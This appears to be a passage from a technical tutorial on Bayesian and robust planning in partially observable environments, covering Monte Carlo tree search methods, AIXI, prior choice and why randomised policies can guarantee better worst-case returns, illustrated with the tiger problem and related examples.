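Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replaced the exhaustive lookahead with simulated runs. Their algorithm, BA-POMCP, extends POMCP, a search method for POMDPs with known probabilities. It builds a tree in which each node is a history h. At each node it records N(h), the number of simulations that passed through h, N(h, a), the number that then took action a, and Q(h, a), the average return that followed. To choose one real action, the planner repeats these steps many times:

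1. Draw a state and a set of counts from the current joint belief.
2. At each history in the tree, take the action with the highest Q(h, a) + c · √(log(N(h) + 1)/N(h, a)). The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight.
3. Simulate that action. Use the counts to draw a next state and an observation, add 1 to the matching count, and move to the longer history.
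4. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with randomly chosen actions.
5. Update N and Q at every history the run passed through.

The planner then takes the action with the highest Q at the root of the tree. After receiving an observation, it updates its belief by simulating the same action from many sampled states and counts and keeping the results whose simulated observation matches the real one.

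The simulator has access to the sampled state and counts, but the action in the tree depends only on the history. Each Q(h, a) averages over all the states and models that could have produced h, so the search can't use information the planner would not have. The exploration term with c affects only which actions the simulations try. The planner chooses its actions in the real environment using the estimated returns.

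Steps 1 and 3 are slow when there are many counts. In the basic version, the simulator copies all the counts for each run and draws a new set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution at every step. Katt and colleagues tested three ways to save time. With *expected models*, the simulator uses the average probabilities instead of drawing a set. With *root sampling* of the model, it draws one complete model at the start of a run, keeps it for the whole run and doesn't update any counts. With *linking states*, it stores only the changes to the counts, which makes copying fast.

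Root sampling keeps the model fixed within each run, but averaging over runs accounts for learning. Suppose the planner with 5 correct and 3 wrong counts listens twice while the tiger stays on the left. With expected models, the probability of two correct sounds is 5/8 × 6/9 = 5/12, or about 0.417, because the first correct sound raises a count. Using 5/8 twice without updating would give about 0.391. With root sampling, each run has a fixed accuracy p and yields two correct sounds with probability p², and the average of p² over the Dirichlet distribution is also 5/12. Katt and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same distribution over histories in general, and that the search converges to a near-optimal value as the number of simulations grows.

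In the tiger problem, all the variants improved their returns over 100 episodes and did equally well for a given number of simulations. The larger test used a network of computers that fail at random. The planner loses 1 for checking a computer, 20 for rebooting it, and 10 per step for each failed computer. Katt and colleagues allowed 5 seconds per decision to run 1,000 simulations. Within that limit, the basic BA-POMCP could handle about 200,000 counts, while combinations of the three changes handled up to 5 million, for a network of ten computers. With six computers, the older lookahead method produced only one result in reasonable time, and it was poor. The basic BA-POMCP had a return of about −198 with up to 5 seconds per decision, and the version with all three changes had a return of about −190 in less than 3. The planner in the six-computer test started with accurate counts, so that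 result is evidence about planning speed but little evidence about learning.

Root sampling of an unknown model came from the work on visible states. Guez and colleagues used it in their algorithm BAMCP, which also draws each probability only when a simulation first needs it. BAMCP beat the other methods on all four benchmarks they tested. On Grid10 it scored 32.7, and the best competitor scored 21.8.

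Approximating the joint belief can cause failures even when the search works correctly. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, added seven irrelevant yes-or-no features to the tiger problem, and the planner had to learn which features affect the sound it hears. Its belief was a limited set of sampled models. In some runs, every model that linked the sound to the tiger dropped out of the set, although the prior had included that link and the recorded history still held evidence for it. The planner then opened doors at random, for an expected reward of −45, and average performance fell as experience grew. Katt and colleagues fixed this by occasionally drawing new models that fit the whole history.

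*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to models learned from data. The method trains several neural networks on a fixed set of recorded transitions, gives each network the same prior probability and updates these probabilities during a run. States are visible, but states and actions are continuous, and the search considers only a growing sample of next states. This distorts the probabilities that root sampling relies on, so the algorithm instead updates its belief at every simulated step. Its average score on twelve simulated robot tasks was 80.3, compared with 76.5 for the best of the other methods. On three simulated fusion-reactor control tasks, its average return was −20.6, compared with −60.5 and −71.0 for two standard methods.

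### AIXI, a prior over every computable environment

All these priors cover a limited family of models. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, has a prior over all environments whose probabilities a computer program can generate. Ross and colleagues describe it as a more general alternative to their own framework. Here, an environment ν is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after each history. It doesn't need states, and its probabilities can depend on the whole past.

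The prior gives each environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits shorter gets about 1,000 times the weight, which is a form of Occam's razor. AIXI chooses the policy π that maximises the sum over ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν). This is the same objective as for the two microphone wirings, but with an infinite list of environments instead of two. A deterministic policy is again optimal.

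No algorithm can compute AIXI exactly. To find K(ν), we would need to know for every shorter program whether it produces the same output. A program that has produced nothing so far may still produce output or may run forever, and Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem shows that no general method can tell which. The formal definition also lets an environment's probabilities add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output.

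Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to length l and running time t. Its computing time per step is proportional to t · 2^l, and 2^l is about 10³⁰ when l is 100 bits. Practical versions would have to use a much smaller family of environments or a rougher search, and Ross and colleagues suggest basing them on Monte Carlo planning.

### Where does the prior come from?

The main objection to this approach is that the planner may have no good reason for its prior. The probabilities it assigns may be arbitrary, and the true model may not be among those it considers.

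Sometimes there is information on which to base the probabilities. Ross and colleagues mention that manufacturers state the accuracy of many sensors, and that records from earlier tasks may exist in medicine or finance. Without such information, a planner can use a flat prior, which gives every value of the unknown probability the same density. But a prior that is flat for the accuracy of a microphone isn't flat for the odds that it is right, so the choice of scale matters. Ross and colleagues prefer Jeffreys' prior, which expresses the same beliefs whichever scale we use.

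A common Bayesian reply is that the prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Ross and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to learn the accuracy of its sensor for judging rocks. They gave it priors with 1 count for a wrong reading and between 2 and 16 for a correct one. The robot reached near-optimal rewards within 100 episodes under every prior. With the most overconfident prior, which had 16 counts for a correct reading, it earned poor rewards at first and took about 80 episodes to reach that level.

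The reply holds only if the planner receives the evidence. In the microphone example with a discount factor of 0.95, a planner that starts with a probability of 0.5 for normal wiring listens forever, so its belief about the wiring never changes. A planner that starts at 0.99 opens a door after a few agreeing sounds and sees the result, so the two planners' beliefs never converge. The prior can have a permanent effect when the policy decides which evidence the planner collects.

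Leaving out the true model can be worse. Suppose the planner thinks the microphone is right either 85% or 65% of the time, but it is wired backwards and is right 15% of the time. Each opened door shows that most of the sounds were wrong, which fits 65% better than 85%, so the planner becomes almost certain of 65%. It then follows the best policy for that accuracy. With a discount factor of 0.95 or 0.99, that policy waits until one side is six sounds ahead and opens the other door. The tiger is behind that door more than 999 times in 1,000, so the planner loses 100 almost every time it opens a door. It never learns the true accuracy, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

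A small prior probability for reversed wiring would prevent this. Suppose the planner assigns 1% probability to reversed wiring and 99% to an accuracy of 65%. If it hears six wrong sounds in a row and then sees the tiger, the probability of reversed wiring rises to about 67%, and a second such run would bring it above 99%. Ross and colleagues advise giving every possible parameter value some prior probability. Under mild conditions, the belief then converges to the truth if the data can distinguish it from the alternatives.

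This advice covers the parameters of a model but not its structure. A planner can't spread its prior over structures that nobody has thought of, such as a third door. Still, a prior can be useful even if it doesn't include the true model. In *Better Optimism By Bayes*, the planner sees descriptions of real mushrooms one at a time and chooses whether to eat each one. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5, and eating a poisonous one loses 15. About 52% are edible, so eating at random loses about 4.6 per mushroom, while ignoring them all earns 0. The prior assumed only that mushrooms come in an unknown number of clusters with similar features, which is not how the data arose. The planner still earned a positive return without any initial examples. Thompson sampling with the same prior did worse.

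Chen and colleagues deal with the problem outside the prior. Where their networks disagree strongly about an action's value, they subtract a penalty from its reward, because all of the networks may be unreliable there. Average performance fell when they removed the penalty. Their planner therefore doesn't maximise expected reward under its prior alone, and the prior doesn't justify the size of the penalty, which is a separate choice.

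AIXI includes every computable environment among its possible models, but its weights depend on program length, which depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes each weight by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. A badly chosen language can give most of the weight to environments that punish exploration. The agent may then never explore, like the planner that listens forever.

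A planner that maximises the worst-case value needs no prior. But Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that the resulting policy may give up performance in the vast majority of cases to do better in a very unlikely one. That would be a bad choice for a microphone with a known failure rate at the factory, but there is no such rate to use when experts disagree about the endangered bird.

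## Why can the best policy be a random one?

A random policy can be best when there are several possible models and no prior over them, because each policy is then judged by its lowest value across the models. If two policies do badly in different models, mixing them can raise that lowest value above what either policy reaches alone. With one known model, mixing can't help, because the mixture's value is only an average of the policies' values.

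### Four ways to open a door

Suppose nature puts the tiger behind one of the two doors before the start, and the planner has no probability for either side. The tiger's two possible positions are the two models. The planner listens once and must then open a door. It hears "left" with probability 0.85 if the tiger is on the left, but hears "right" with probability only 0.60 if the tiger is on the right.

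We can score a policy by p, the probability that it avoids the tiger. With the usual rewards of 10 for avoiding the tiger and −100 for finding it, the expected reward is 110p − 100, minus 1 for listening, so it rises with p. A deterministic policy assigns one door to each of the two sounds, so there are four such policies.

| Policy | Avoids a tiger on the left | Avoids a tiger on the right | Worst case |
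|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door opposite the sound | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always open the left door | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always open the right door | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the door the sound came from | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The best deterministic policy opens the door opposite the sound and guarantees 0.60. It does worst when the tiger is on the right, where always opening the left door never fails. The planner can therefore toss a weighted coin before the start, following the opposite-door policy with probability 0.8 and always opening the left door with probability 0.2.

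- If the tiger is on the left, the planner avoids it with probability 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68.
- If the tiger is on the right, the planner avoids it with probability 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68.

The guarantee rises from 0.60 to 0.68. No other weights for these two policies give as high a guarantee, because more weight on the opposite-door policy gives a worse result when the tiger is on the right, and less weight gives a worse result when the tiger is on the left.

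The planner can also toss the coin after it hears the sound. Both policies open the left door after "right", so the planner does that for certain. After "left", the policies open different doors, so the planner opens the right door with probability 0.8 and the left with probability 0.2.

The policies in the best mixture don't have to be best in any single model. If the planner knew where the tiger was, it would always open the door without the tiger, but tossing a fair coin between "always left" and "always right" guarantees only 0.5. The better mixture relies mainly on the opposite-door policy, which isn't best in either model. Brice and colleagues give a one-step example in which mixing the best action for each of two models guarantees 0.5, while an even mixture of two other actions, neither of them best in either model, guarantees 0.75. So a planner can't find the best mixture by solving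 each model separately and tossing a coin between the solutions.

A random policy can be best even when the state isn't hidden. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018; first appeared in 2014) studies planners that see the state but don't know which of two transition models is true. Its motivating case is a treatment guideline that has to work for two populations of patients whom doctors can't tell apart. In one example, the planner must choose between two actions, each of which reaches the target in only one of the models. Only a policy that randomises reaches it with probability 0.5 in both.

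A random policy isn't always better when there are several possible models, though. If the planner heard the tiger correctly with probability 0.85 on both sides, the opposite-door policy would guarantee 0.85, and no mixture would do better.

### Noise can do part of the coin's work

If the planner may listen three times before it opens a door, it can guarantee a better result and has new ways to avoid choosing at random. It should open the right door after three "left"s, and the left door after one "left" or none. The difficult case is two "left"s and one "right".

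A deterministic policy that only counts the sounds must open the same door after every history with two "left"s and one "right". Its worst-case probability of avoiding the tiger is 0.648 if it opens the right door and 0.614 if it opens the left door. But these sounds can arrive in three orders, and a deterministic policy that uses the order can open the right door after two of them and the left door after the third. It then avoids a tiger on the left with probability 0.831 and one on the right with probability 0.744, so its worst case is 0.744.

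With one known model, the order of the sounds wouldn't matter. Here it does, because the planner can use it in place of a coin to randomize its choice, though it allows only a few possible splits. With a coin, the planner opens the right door after about 52% of these histories, whatever the order of the sounds, and guarantees 0.785.

As the number of sounds grows, each history becomes less probable, so the planner can split the histories more finely and the coin adds less and less. The guarantee approaches 1 but never reaches it. Raskin and Sankur prove the same for one of their examples, where a planner that tests the environment for long enough before committing can make its chance of success as close to 1 as it likes in both models, but no policy succeeds with probability 1 in both. Without a limit on the number of steps, there may be no best policy, because every policy can be improved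 on.

### The prior behind the mixture

To show that no policy can guarantee more than 0.68 with one sound, we only need to find one prior under which no policy averages more than 0.68. A policy's worst case can't exceed its average under any prior, so no policy's worst case can exceed 0.68.

Suppose the tiger is on the left with probability p. The opposite-door policy avoids it with probability 0.85p + 0.60(1 − p), and "always left" avoids it with probability 1 − p. These probabilities are equal when p = 0.32, where both are 0.68. Under this prior, the other two deterministic policies avoid the tiger with probability 0.32. Every random policy's probability of avoiding the tiger is a weighted average of these four numbers, so none exceeds 0.68.

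John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a prior always exists in finite problems. With a finite horizon there are finitely many deterministic policies, so we can write their values in a table with a row for each policy σ and a column for each model. The planner picks a row, nature picks a column, and both may randomise. The theorem then says that

maximum over π of the minimum over i of V(π, Mᵢ) = minimum over p of the maximum over σ of the sum over i of pᵢ · V(σ, Mᵢ)

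where π ranges over all policies, p over all priors and σ over the deterministic policies. The left side is the best guarantee. The right side is what a planner could earn if it knew the prior, when the prior is as unfavourable as possible. Bovy and colleagues (2026) use this equality to carry results about single POMDPs over to sets of models.

To see geometrically why the two sides are equal, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its values under each model.

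1. Mixing two policies gives a point on the line between theirs, so the points of all policies together form a convex set.
2. Let v be the best guarantee. No policy has a value above v in every model, so the convex set doesn't overlap with the region where every coordinate exceeds v.
3. Two convex sets that don't overlap always have a straight line between them, or a flat surface if there are more than two models.
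4. The slope of that line gives each model a weight. None of the weights is negative, and after rescaling they add up to 1, so they form a prior. Under this prior, no policy is worth more than v.

In the tiger example, the line runs through the points (0.85, 0.60) and (0, 1), and its weights are 0.32 and 0.68.

The same prior explains why the planner randomises only after hearing "left". Under it, the tiger is then equally likely to be on either side, since 0.32 × 0.85 and 0.68 × 0.40 are both 0.272. Both doors are equally good, so choosing between them at random doesn't lower the expected reward. After "right", the tiger is on the right with probability of about 0.89, so the planner always opens the left door.

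Finding the prior isn't enough to determine the policy, however. At p = 0.32, the opposite-door policy, "always left" and any mixture of them all maximise expected value, but their worst-case values range from 0 to 0.68. The planner still has to choose the weights that make the mixture's value the same in both models.

Bovy and colleagues (2025) treat the problem as a larger POMDP whose hidden state includes the index of the true model, but let nature choose the starting distribution over the index. The value function is convex in that distribution and reaches its minimum at the least favourable prior. Two linear programs find this prior and the planner's mixture of policies.

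### How many policies does the mixture need?

The number of deterministic policies grows very fast with the number of steps. In the ordinary tiger problem with three steps, a deterministic policy makes one choice at the start, one after each of the two possible sounds, and one after each of the four possible pairs of sounds. Each of these seven choices is among three actions, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 policies. With four steps there are more than 14 million.

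Brice and colleagues prove that if there are n models and some policy guarantees a value λ, then a mixture of at most n deterministic policies also guarantees λ. With two possible hearing accuracies, the planner needs at most two of the 2,187 deterministic policies, but it still has to find them.

1. Each policy is again a point with n coordinates, and the point of a random policy is a weighted average of the points of deterministic ones. Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result in geometry, says that any weighted average of points in n dimensions is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them.
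2. These n + 1 points are the corners of a solid shape, such as a triangle if n = 2 or a pyramid if n = 3. Starting from the random policy's point, increase all the coordinates by the same amount until the point reaches the edge of the shape. No value has fallen on the way. The side that the point has reached has at most n corners, so n policies are enough.

With n possible models, the best policy may have to randomize over n deterministic policies. Suppose a prize lies behind one of n doors, and the planner may open only one and has no information about where the prize is. If it never opens a particular door, its worst-case chance of finding the prize is 0. If it opens each door with probability 1/n, it guarantees a 1/n chance.

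The bound limits how much randomness the planner needs, but not how long or complicated each of the n policies is. Each may still depend on the whole history.

### From one draw to a draw at each history

Kuhn's theorem, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1953, makes mixed and behavioural policies equally powerful for a planner that forgets nothing.

One direction uses the trick from the single-model proof, where the planner makes all its random draws in advance. For the other direction, Bovy and colleagues (2025) give an explicit formula. Let the mixed policy draw the deterministic policy σⱼ with probability wⱼ. After a history h, keep only the policies that would have taken every action in h. The behavioural policy then takes action a with probability

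(total weight of the kept policies that choose a after h) / (total weight of all the kept policies)

Let W(h) be the total weight of the policies kept after h. Drawing action a after h contributes a factor of W(h followed by a)/W(h). When we multiply the factors along a run, each denominator cancels the numerator before it. The product is therefore the total weight of the policies that would have taken all the actions in the run, which is the probability that the mixed policy takes them. The calculation doesn't involve the model, so under every model the two policies give each run the same probability, and their worst-case values are equal.

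In the uneven-hearing example, both policies begin by listening, so the planner keeps both and the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2. In other problems, the planner has to remember its own earlier actions. Suppose a lock has two buttons, A and B, and its code is either AA or BB. The planner learns nothing between the two presses. Under the best mixed policy, it tosses a fair coin to choose between AA and BB, which opens the lock with probability 0.5 whichever code is right. Under the equivalent behavioural policy, the planner presses A or B with equal probability and then presses the same button again, because after A only the policy "AA" remains. It therefore has to remember which button it pressed first.

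If the planner forgets which button it pressed first, it can't be sure of pressing the same one again. It has to choose each press independently, and the best it can do is toss a fair coin each time, which opens the lock with probability 0.25. It could get back to 0.5 by tossing one coin before the start and remembering the result.

### When does the coin help?

The guarantee of 0.68 holds only if nature places the tiger without seeing how the coin lands. Nature may know the coin's weights, because the planner is equally likely to avoid the tiger on either side. If nature saw the coin land first, it would put the tiger on the left when the planner was going to open the left door regardless of the sound, and on the right when the planner was going to follow the sound. The planner would then avoid the tiger with probability 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48, which is worse than the 0.60 it gets without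 a coin.

The two cases differ in the order of two operations. If the coin is hidden, we first average over the coin and then take the worst model:

minimum over i of [ the sum over j of wⱼ · V(σⱼ, Mᵢ) ]

If nature sees the coin, we first take the worst model for each policy and then average:

the sum over j of wⱼ · [ minimum over i of V(σⱼ, Mᵢ) ]

The second expression is an average of worst cases, so it can't exceed the best worst case of a deterministic policy. Randomising therefore doesn't help if nature sees the result of the coin toss before choosing. This can matter in practice if a real adversary chooses the conditions and can predict the output of the planner's random number generator.

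The same two expressions give a second condition, which is that the planner must care about the average over the coin. Suppose a hospital assigns patients to two treatments at random, in proportions that guarantee a good success rate in both of Raskin and Sankur's populations. The hospital's success rate across all its patients then has a better worst case than it would under either treatment alone. But a patient who learns which treatment the coin chose may object that it works badly in one of the populations. The relevant number for that patient is the worst case of the treatment drawn, which the coin hasn't improved.

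If the hospital treats many patients from the same unknown population, it can hedge without a coin by diversifying across patients, for example by assigning 800 of every 1,000 to one treatment and 200 to the other. Each decision can then be deterministic. A planner that acts only once has nothing to diversify across, so it needs the coin, and its guarantee holds before the toss but may not hold afterwards.

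### Does the planner need an enemy?

A natural objection is that no one is trying to beat the planner. A tiger doesn't choose its door by working out the planner's policy, and a planner that prepares for the worst model gives up reward to guard against an adversary that may not exist. The blog post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* begins with a related intuition, that randomising helps against other agents but not against an environment. One reader defended part of this intuition, arguing that another player can adapt to a strategy, whereas an environment can only react to actions.

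In the tiger example with an even prior, the opposite-door policy avoids the tiger with probability 0.725, while the more cautious mixture avoids it with probability 0.68. A planner that believed in a prior would have no reason to prefer the mixture.

The minimax theorem strengthens the objection by showing that the cautious planner acts as if the tiger were on the left with probability 0.32. This least favourable prior depends on how accurately the planner hears. If the planner heard a tiger on the right correctly with probability 0.70 instead of 0.60, the prior would fall to about 0.26. Better hearing is not evidence about the tiger's location, so 0.32 can't be a reasonable estimate of the probability that the tiger is on the left.

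"Nature" is a way of writing a minimum over the models and was never meant as an estimate. The guarantee of 0.68 holds in both models whether or not anyone chose between them. An even prior would be arbitrary. It gives an expected value of 0.725, but the planner gets 0.60 if the tiger is on the right and has no evidence that this case is rare.

How much reward the planner gives up depends on how well it can tell the models apart as it goes. Bovy and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated robot that collects rocks on a grid. The models differ in which rocks are good, and the robot can check rocks from a distance with a noisy sensor. The policy with the best worst case earned nearly as much as the best policy for each model would earn if that model were known to be true. It earned far more than a policy that was best for one model earned when a different one was true. The robot in this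 problem can learn a good deal about the true model before it commits. In the tiger example, the planner has only one unreliable sound, and its probability of success falls from 1 with a known position to 0.68.

The reply works less well if no policy helps in one of the models. If a third model has tigers behind both doors, every policy has a worst case of 0, so the mixture no longer scores higher than opening a door at random. One remedy is to minimise the largest *regret*, the difference between what the best policy for a model would earn in it and what the chosen policy earns. Every policy has a regret of 0 in the third model, so that model no longer affects the choice, and the planner returns to the 0.8 to 0.2 mixture. Bovy and colleagues (2025) mention that some methods for training agents across many environments minimise regret instead of maximising the worst case.

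A planner without a prior therefore still has to judge which models belong on the list, and a single far-fetched model can determine the whole policy. The worst-case objective is most convincing when each model is supported by serious arguments, as with the experts who disagree about the endangered bird.

### Randomising to make up for missing memory

A planner with one known model can still have a reason to randomise if its policy has no memory. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, studied policies that choose each action using only the latest observation. They wanted to avoid tracking a belief, which takes a lot of computation and usually requires the learner to know the number of hidden states in advance.

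Their example has two states, 1a and 1b, which look identical. In 1a, action A earns −R and leaves the state unchanged, while action B earns R and moves to 1b. In 1b, B earns −R and leaves the state unchanged, while A earns R and moves to 1a. The planner doesn't see its rewards. Because the states look the same, a deterministic policy without memory must always take the same action. It may earn R once, but then it earns −R at every step.

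The expected total rewards below are for R = 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state.

| Way of choosing actions | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always A, or always B | −9 |
| A or B with probability 0.5 each, drawn afresh at every step | 0 |
| A and B in turn | 9 |
| The best action when the planner can see the state | 10 |

The random policy beats both deterministic policies without memory, by a margin that grows without limit as R grows. One reader of the blog post that retells this example called randomness "one way to counter state when you don't have state". The random policy is still far worse than alternating. Taking A once leads to state 1a from either state, so after its first step a planner that alternates always knows which state it is in.

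In this example the planner has to toss a coin at every step. A single toss at the start would only choose between "always A" and "always B", both of which are worth −9. By contrast, in the lock example a planner without memory needed a single draw to coordinate its two presses. So without memory, mixed and behavioural policies are no longer interchangeable, and either kind can be better.

The single-model proof fails here because a policy without memory applies the same rule at every step. If it takes A with probability q, it earns −(1 − 2q)² per step in the long run. This is a curve that peaks at q = 0.5, rather than a straight line that peaks at one end, because q affects both which state the planner is likely to be in and what it does there.

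If the policy may also depend on the time step, deterministic policies are again enough for a single model, as Bovy and colleagues (2026) note. Each combination of time step and observation comes up at most once in a run. If we hold the rest of the policy fixed, the expected total reward is therefore a weighted average of the expected totals from always taking each action at that combination. We can replace the random choice there with its best action without lowering the expected reward, and repeat this for each combination in turn. In the two-state example, this gives the policy that takes A at odd steps and B at even ones.

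Randomness can also help a planner that can't count its steps. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, which readers of the blog post compared with this example, a driver needs to take the second exit from a road. The exits look alike, and the driver doesn't remember whether one has already gone by. A driver who always turns off takes the first exit, and one who never turns off misses both, so only a driver who turns off at random has any chance of taking the second.

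With several models, a planner may still need to randomise even if it knows the time step. On the lock, a planner that knows which press it is making but forgets the earlier one guarantees 0 with any deterministic policy and 0.25 with two independent coin tosses. Both reasons to randomise apply here, and the lack of memory keeps this planner from reaching the 0.5 that a planner with full memory can guarantee.

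## What may nature choose, and when?

A policy's worst-case value is the return it gets against nature's most damaging choice, so it depends on what nature may choose and when. Nature may choose the unknown probabilities once, or again at every step. It may choose before or after it sees the planner's action. It may choose the probabilities for each state separately, or one choice may fix them for several states together.

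Bovy and colleagues (2024) illustrate the timing of nature's choices with a delivery drone that receives only estimates of its location. The planner knows only a range for the probability that the drone drifts off course. If a dented blade causes the drift, the probability stays the same for the whole flight (*static uncertainty*), but if wind causes it, the probability can change at every step (*dynamic uncertainty*).

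Some cases fall between static and dynamic uncertainty. Suppose a town creates no-fly zones and tries out several locations for its drone monitors. The probability of detection varies until the monitors are in their final locations, then stays fixed. Bovy and colleagues describe all these cases with a *stickiness* rule, which specifies when nature's choice of each probability becomes permanent. Under full stickiness, all choices are permanent from the start (static uncertainty). Under zero stickiness, no choice ever becomes permanent (dynamic uncertainty).

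### One microphone, four sets of rules

The example of the microphone that may be wired backwards shows how much these rules can matter. The microphone picks up the correct side with probability 0.85 if the wiring is normal and 0.15 if it is reversed. The planner sees its rewards and has a discount factor of 0.99, but now it has no prior over the wirings.

| What nature may do | Best worst-case value |
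|---|---|
| Choose the wiring once | Between 35 and 60 |
| Choose the wiring again before each sound, unseen by the planner | −100 |
| Choose the wiring again before each sound, with the planner seeing the choice afterwards | About 106 |
| Choose once, but separately for a tiger on the left and a tiger on the right | −100 |

If nature chooses once, the planner can listen 15 times, open a door and compare the sounds with the tiger's position. It is then almost certain of the wiring and earns more than 35 in total under either wiring.

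If nature chooses the wiring again before each sound, it can do so by tossing a fair coin. Every sound is then right half the time, whatever came before, so listening gives the planner no information. Opening a door gives an average reward of −45, and the planner can do no better than listen forever, which is worth −100. But if the planner sees each choice after the sound, it can decode every sound and do as well as if it had known the wiring from the start.

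In the last row, nature gives the sound "left" probability 0.85 for both positions of the tiger. The sounds again contain no information about the tiger, even though nature never changes its choice.

The last row is an example of *rectangularity*. A set of models is (s, a)-rectangular if nature's options for each state-action pair don't depend on its choices for the others, so the set is a product of separate sets U(s, a). Wind that varies from place to place might fit this description, but a dented blade doesn't, because it affects the drone everywhere. In the microphone example, a single wiring fixes the accuracy for both positions of the tiger, so the set in the first row isn't rectangular. Choosing the two accuracies separately would add models that no wiring could produce.

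Nature's choices at different times can also depend on each other. *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Rasouli and Saghafian, 2018) gives the example of a physician who decides twice whether to treat a patient. An untreated patient who is sick stays sick with probability α, which is either 0.5 or 0.9. At the second decision, treating a sick patient is worth −16. Not treating is worth −15 if α is 0.5 and −19 if it is 0.9. If α is the same both times and the physician has seen that it was 0.5, not treating is better. If nature may choose α again, the earlier value is no evidence about the next one, so the physician has to allow for −19 and should treat.

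### With visible states, timing can be irrelevant

Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) showed that static and dynamic uncertainty give the same worst-case value if the planner sees the state and the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular. The result covers finite and discounted infinite horizons.

Under these conditions, the Bellman equation needs only one extra minimisation, as Suilen sets out in seminar slides on robust planning:

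V(s) = maximum over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · minimum over u in U(s, a) of the sum over s′ of Pᵤ(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here Pᵤ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ when nature chooses u. Rectangularity allows a separate minimum for each state and action.

With an infinite horizon, the best policy takes the same action every time it reaches a given state. The most damaging u for that state and action depends only on the values V(s′), so it is also the same every time. Nature therefore loses nothing if it can't change its choice. With a finite horizon, the same argument works if the number of steps left counts as part of the state.

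### Memory gives nature a reason to change

If states are hidden, the planner may act differently in the same state after different histories, so the most damaging probability for that state can also depend on the history.

Bovy and colleagues (2024) give an example with two hidden states, here called X and Y. The planner first receives one of two signals, each with probability 0.5. After the first signal, the state is X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. After the second, it is always Y. The state then changes in a way the planner can't see, and the planner chooses action a or b. Only one action earns a reward.

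| Hidden state | Probability | Action that earns a reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | p | a | 200 |
| X | 1 − p | b | 100 |
| Y | q | b | 200 |
| Y | 1 − q | a | 100 |

Nature can set p and q anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, independently of each other, so the set is (s, a)-rectangular.

If nature must choose p and q once, the best policy takes a with probability 1/3 after the first signal and 0.7 after the second, which guarantees an expected reward of 66 2/3. Under this policy, the expected reward doesn't depend on p. It doesn't depend on q either, because raising q by 0.1 adds 0.5 through the first signal and subtracts 0.5 through the second.

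If nature may choose again after each signal, it can set q to 0.1 after the first signal and 0.9 after the second. The same policy then earns only 62 2/3. The planner does better by lowering the probability of a after the second signal from 0.7 to 2/3, so that q no longer affects the result there. Nature still gains a little by setting q to 0.1 after the first signal, and the most the planner can guarantee is 65 1/2.

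The gap between 66 2/3 and 65 1/2 is small, but it proves that Iyengar's result fails when states are hidden. Giving nature more freedom never helps the planner, because a nature that may change its choice can also keep it. A policy's guarantee against dynamic uncertainty therefore also holds against static uncertainty. The microphone example shows that this guarantee can be far below what the planner could get by relying on the wiring staying the same.

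Partial stickiness can give a value between those for full and zero stickiness. Bovy and colleagues extend the example so that p and q can affect the run twice. The best guarantee is then about 74.0 if nature chooses once and about 70.8 if it may always choose again. It is 71.9 if a probability becomes permanent as soon as it could have affected a transition, given what nature has observed.

### Before or after the planner's action?

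A second example from Bovy and colleagues has a single decision and no hidden state. Action a earns 300 with probability p, and action b earns 300 with probability 1 − p. Nature chooses p between 0.1 and 0.9.

If nature sees the action first, it sets p to 0.1 after a and to 0.9 after b. Every policy then earns 30. If nature chooses p first, the planner can toss a fair coin between the actions and earn 150 on average, whatever p is.

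In both versions, nature knows the planner's policy, but in only one does it also see the result of the planner's random draw, as in the earlier example where nature placed the tiger after seeing the coin land. Here nature gains from waiting because one probability governs both actions. If each action had its own probability of success between 0.1 and 0.9, nature could set both to 0.1 in advance, and both versions would be worth 30. When nature's choices are permanent, the order can matter even if it chooses independently for each action. Bovy and colleagues give an example where it does, because a nature that moves second sees the planner's first action before committing for the whole run.

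Rasouli and Saghafian conclude that if nature observes the planner's actions perfectly, some deterministic policy is optimal. This conclusion can fail if nature has no choice left to make after the action that matters. In the example with two signals, the planner's only real decision comes after p and q have taken effect, so showing nature every action changes nothing. If nature may choose again after each signal, the best deterministic policy in this example guarantees 19.5, compared with 65.5 for the best random policy.

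### The game behind a robust POMDP

Bovy and colleagues (2024) turn these rules into a *partially observable stochastic game*, in which two players take turns and each sees only its own observations. When the planner moves first, each step has three parts.

1. The planner chooses an action. The game's state records this action, the hidden state of the environment and any probabilities that are already permanent.
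2. Nature receives its own observation and sees the action. It then chooses values for all the unknown probabilities, keeping the permanent ones as they are.
3. The environment moves according to these probabilities, and the stickiness rule determines which of them become permanent.

If nature moves first, it chooses before seeing the action. Each policy in the robust POMDP corresponds to exactly one policy in the game, and the two policies have the same value.

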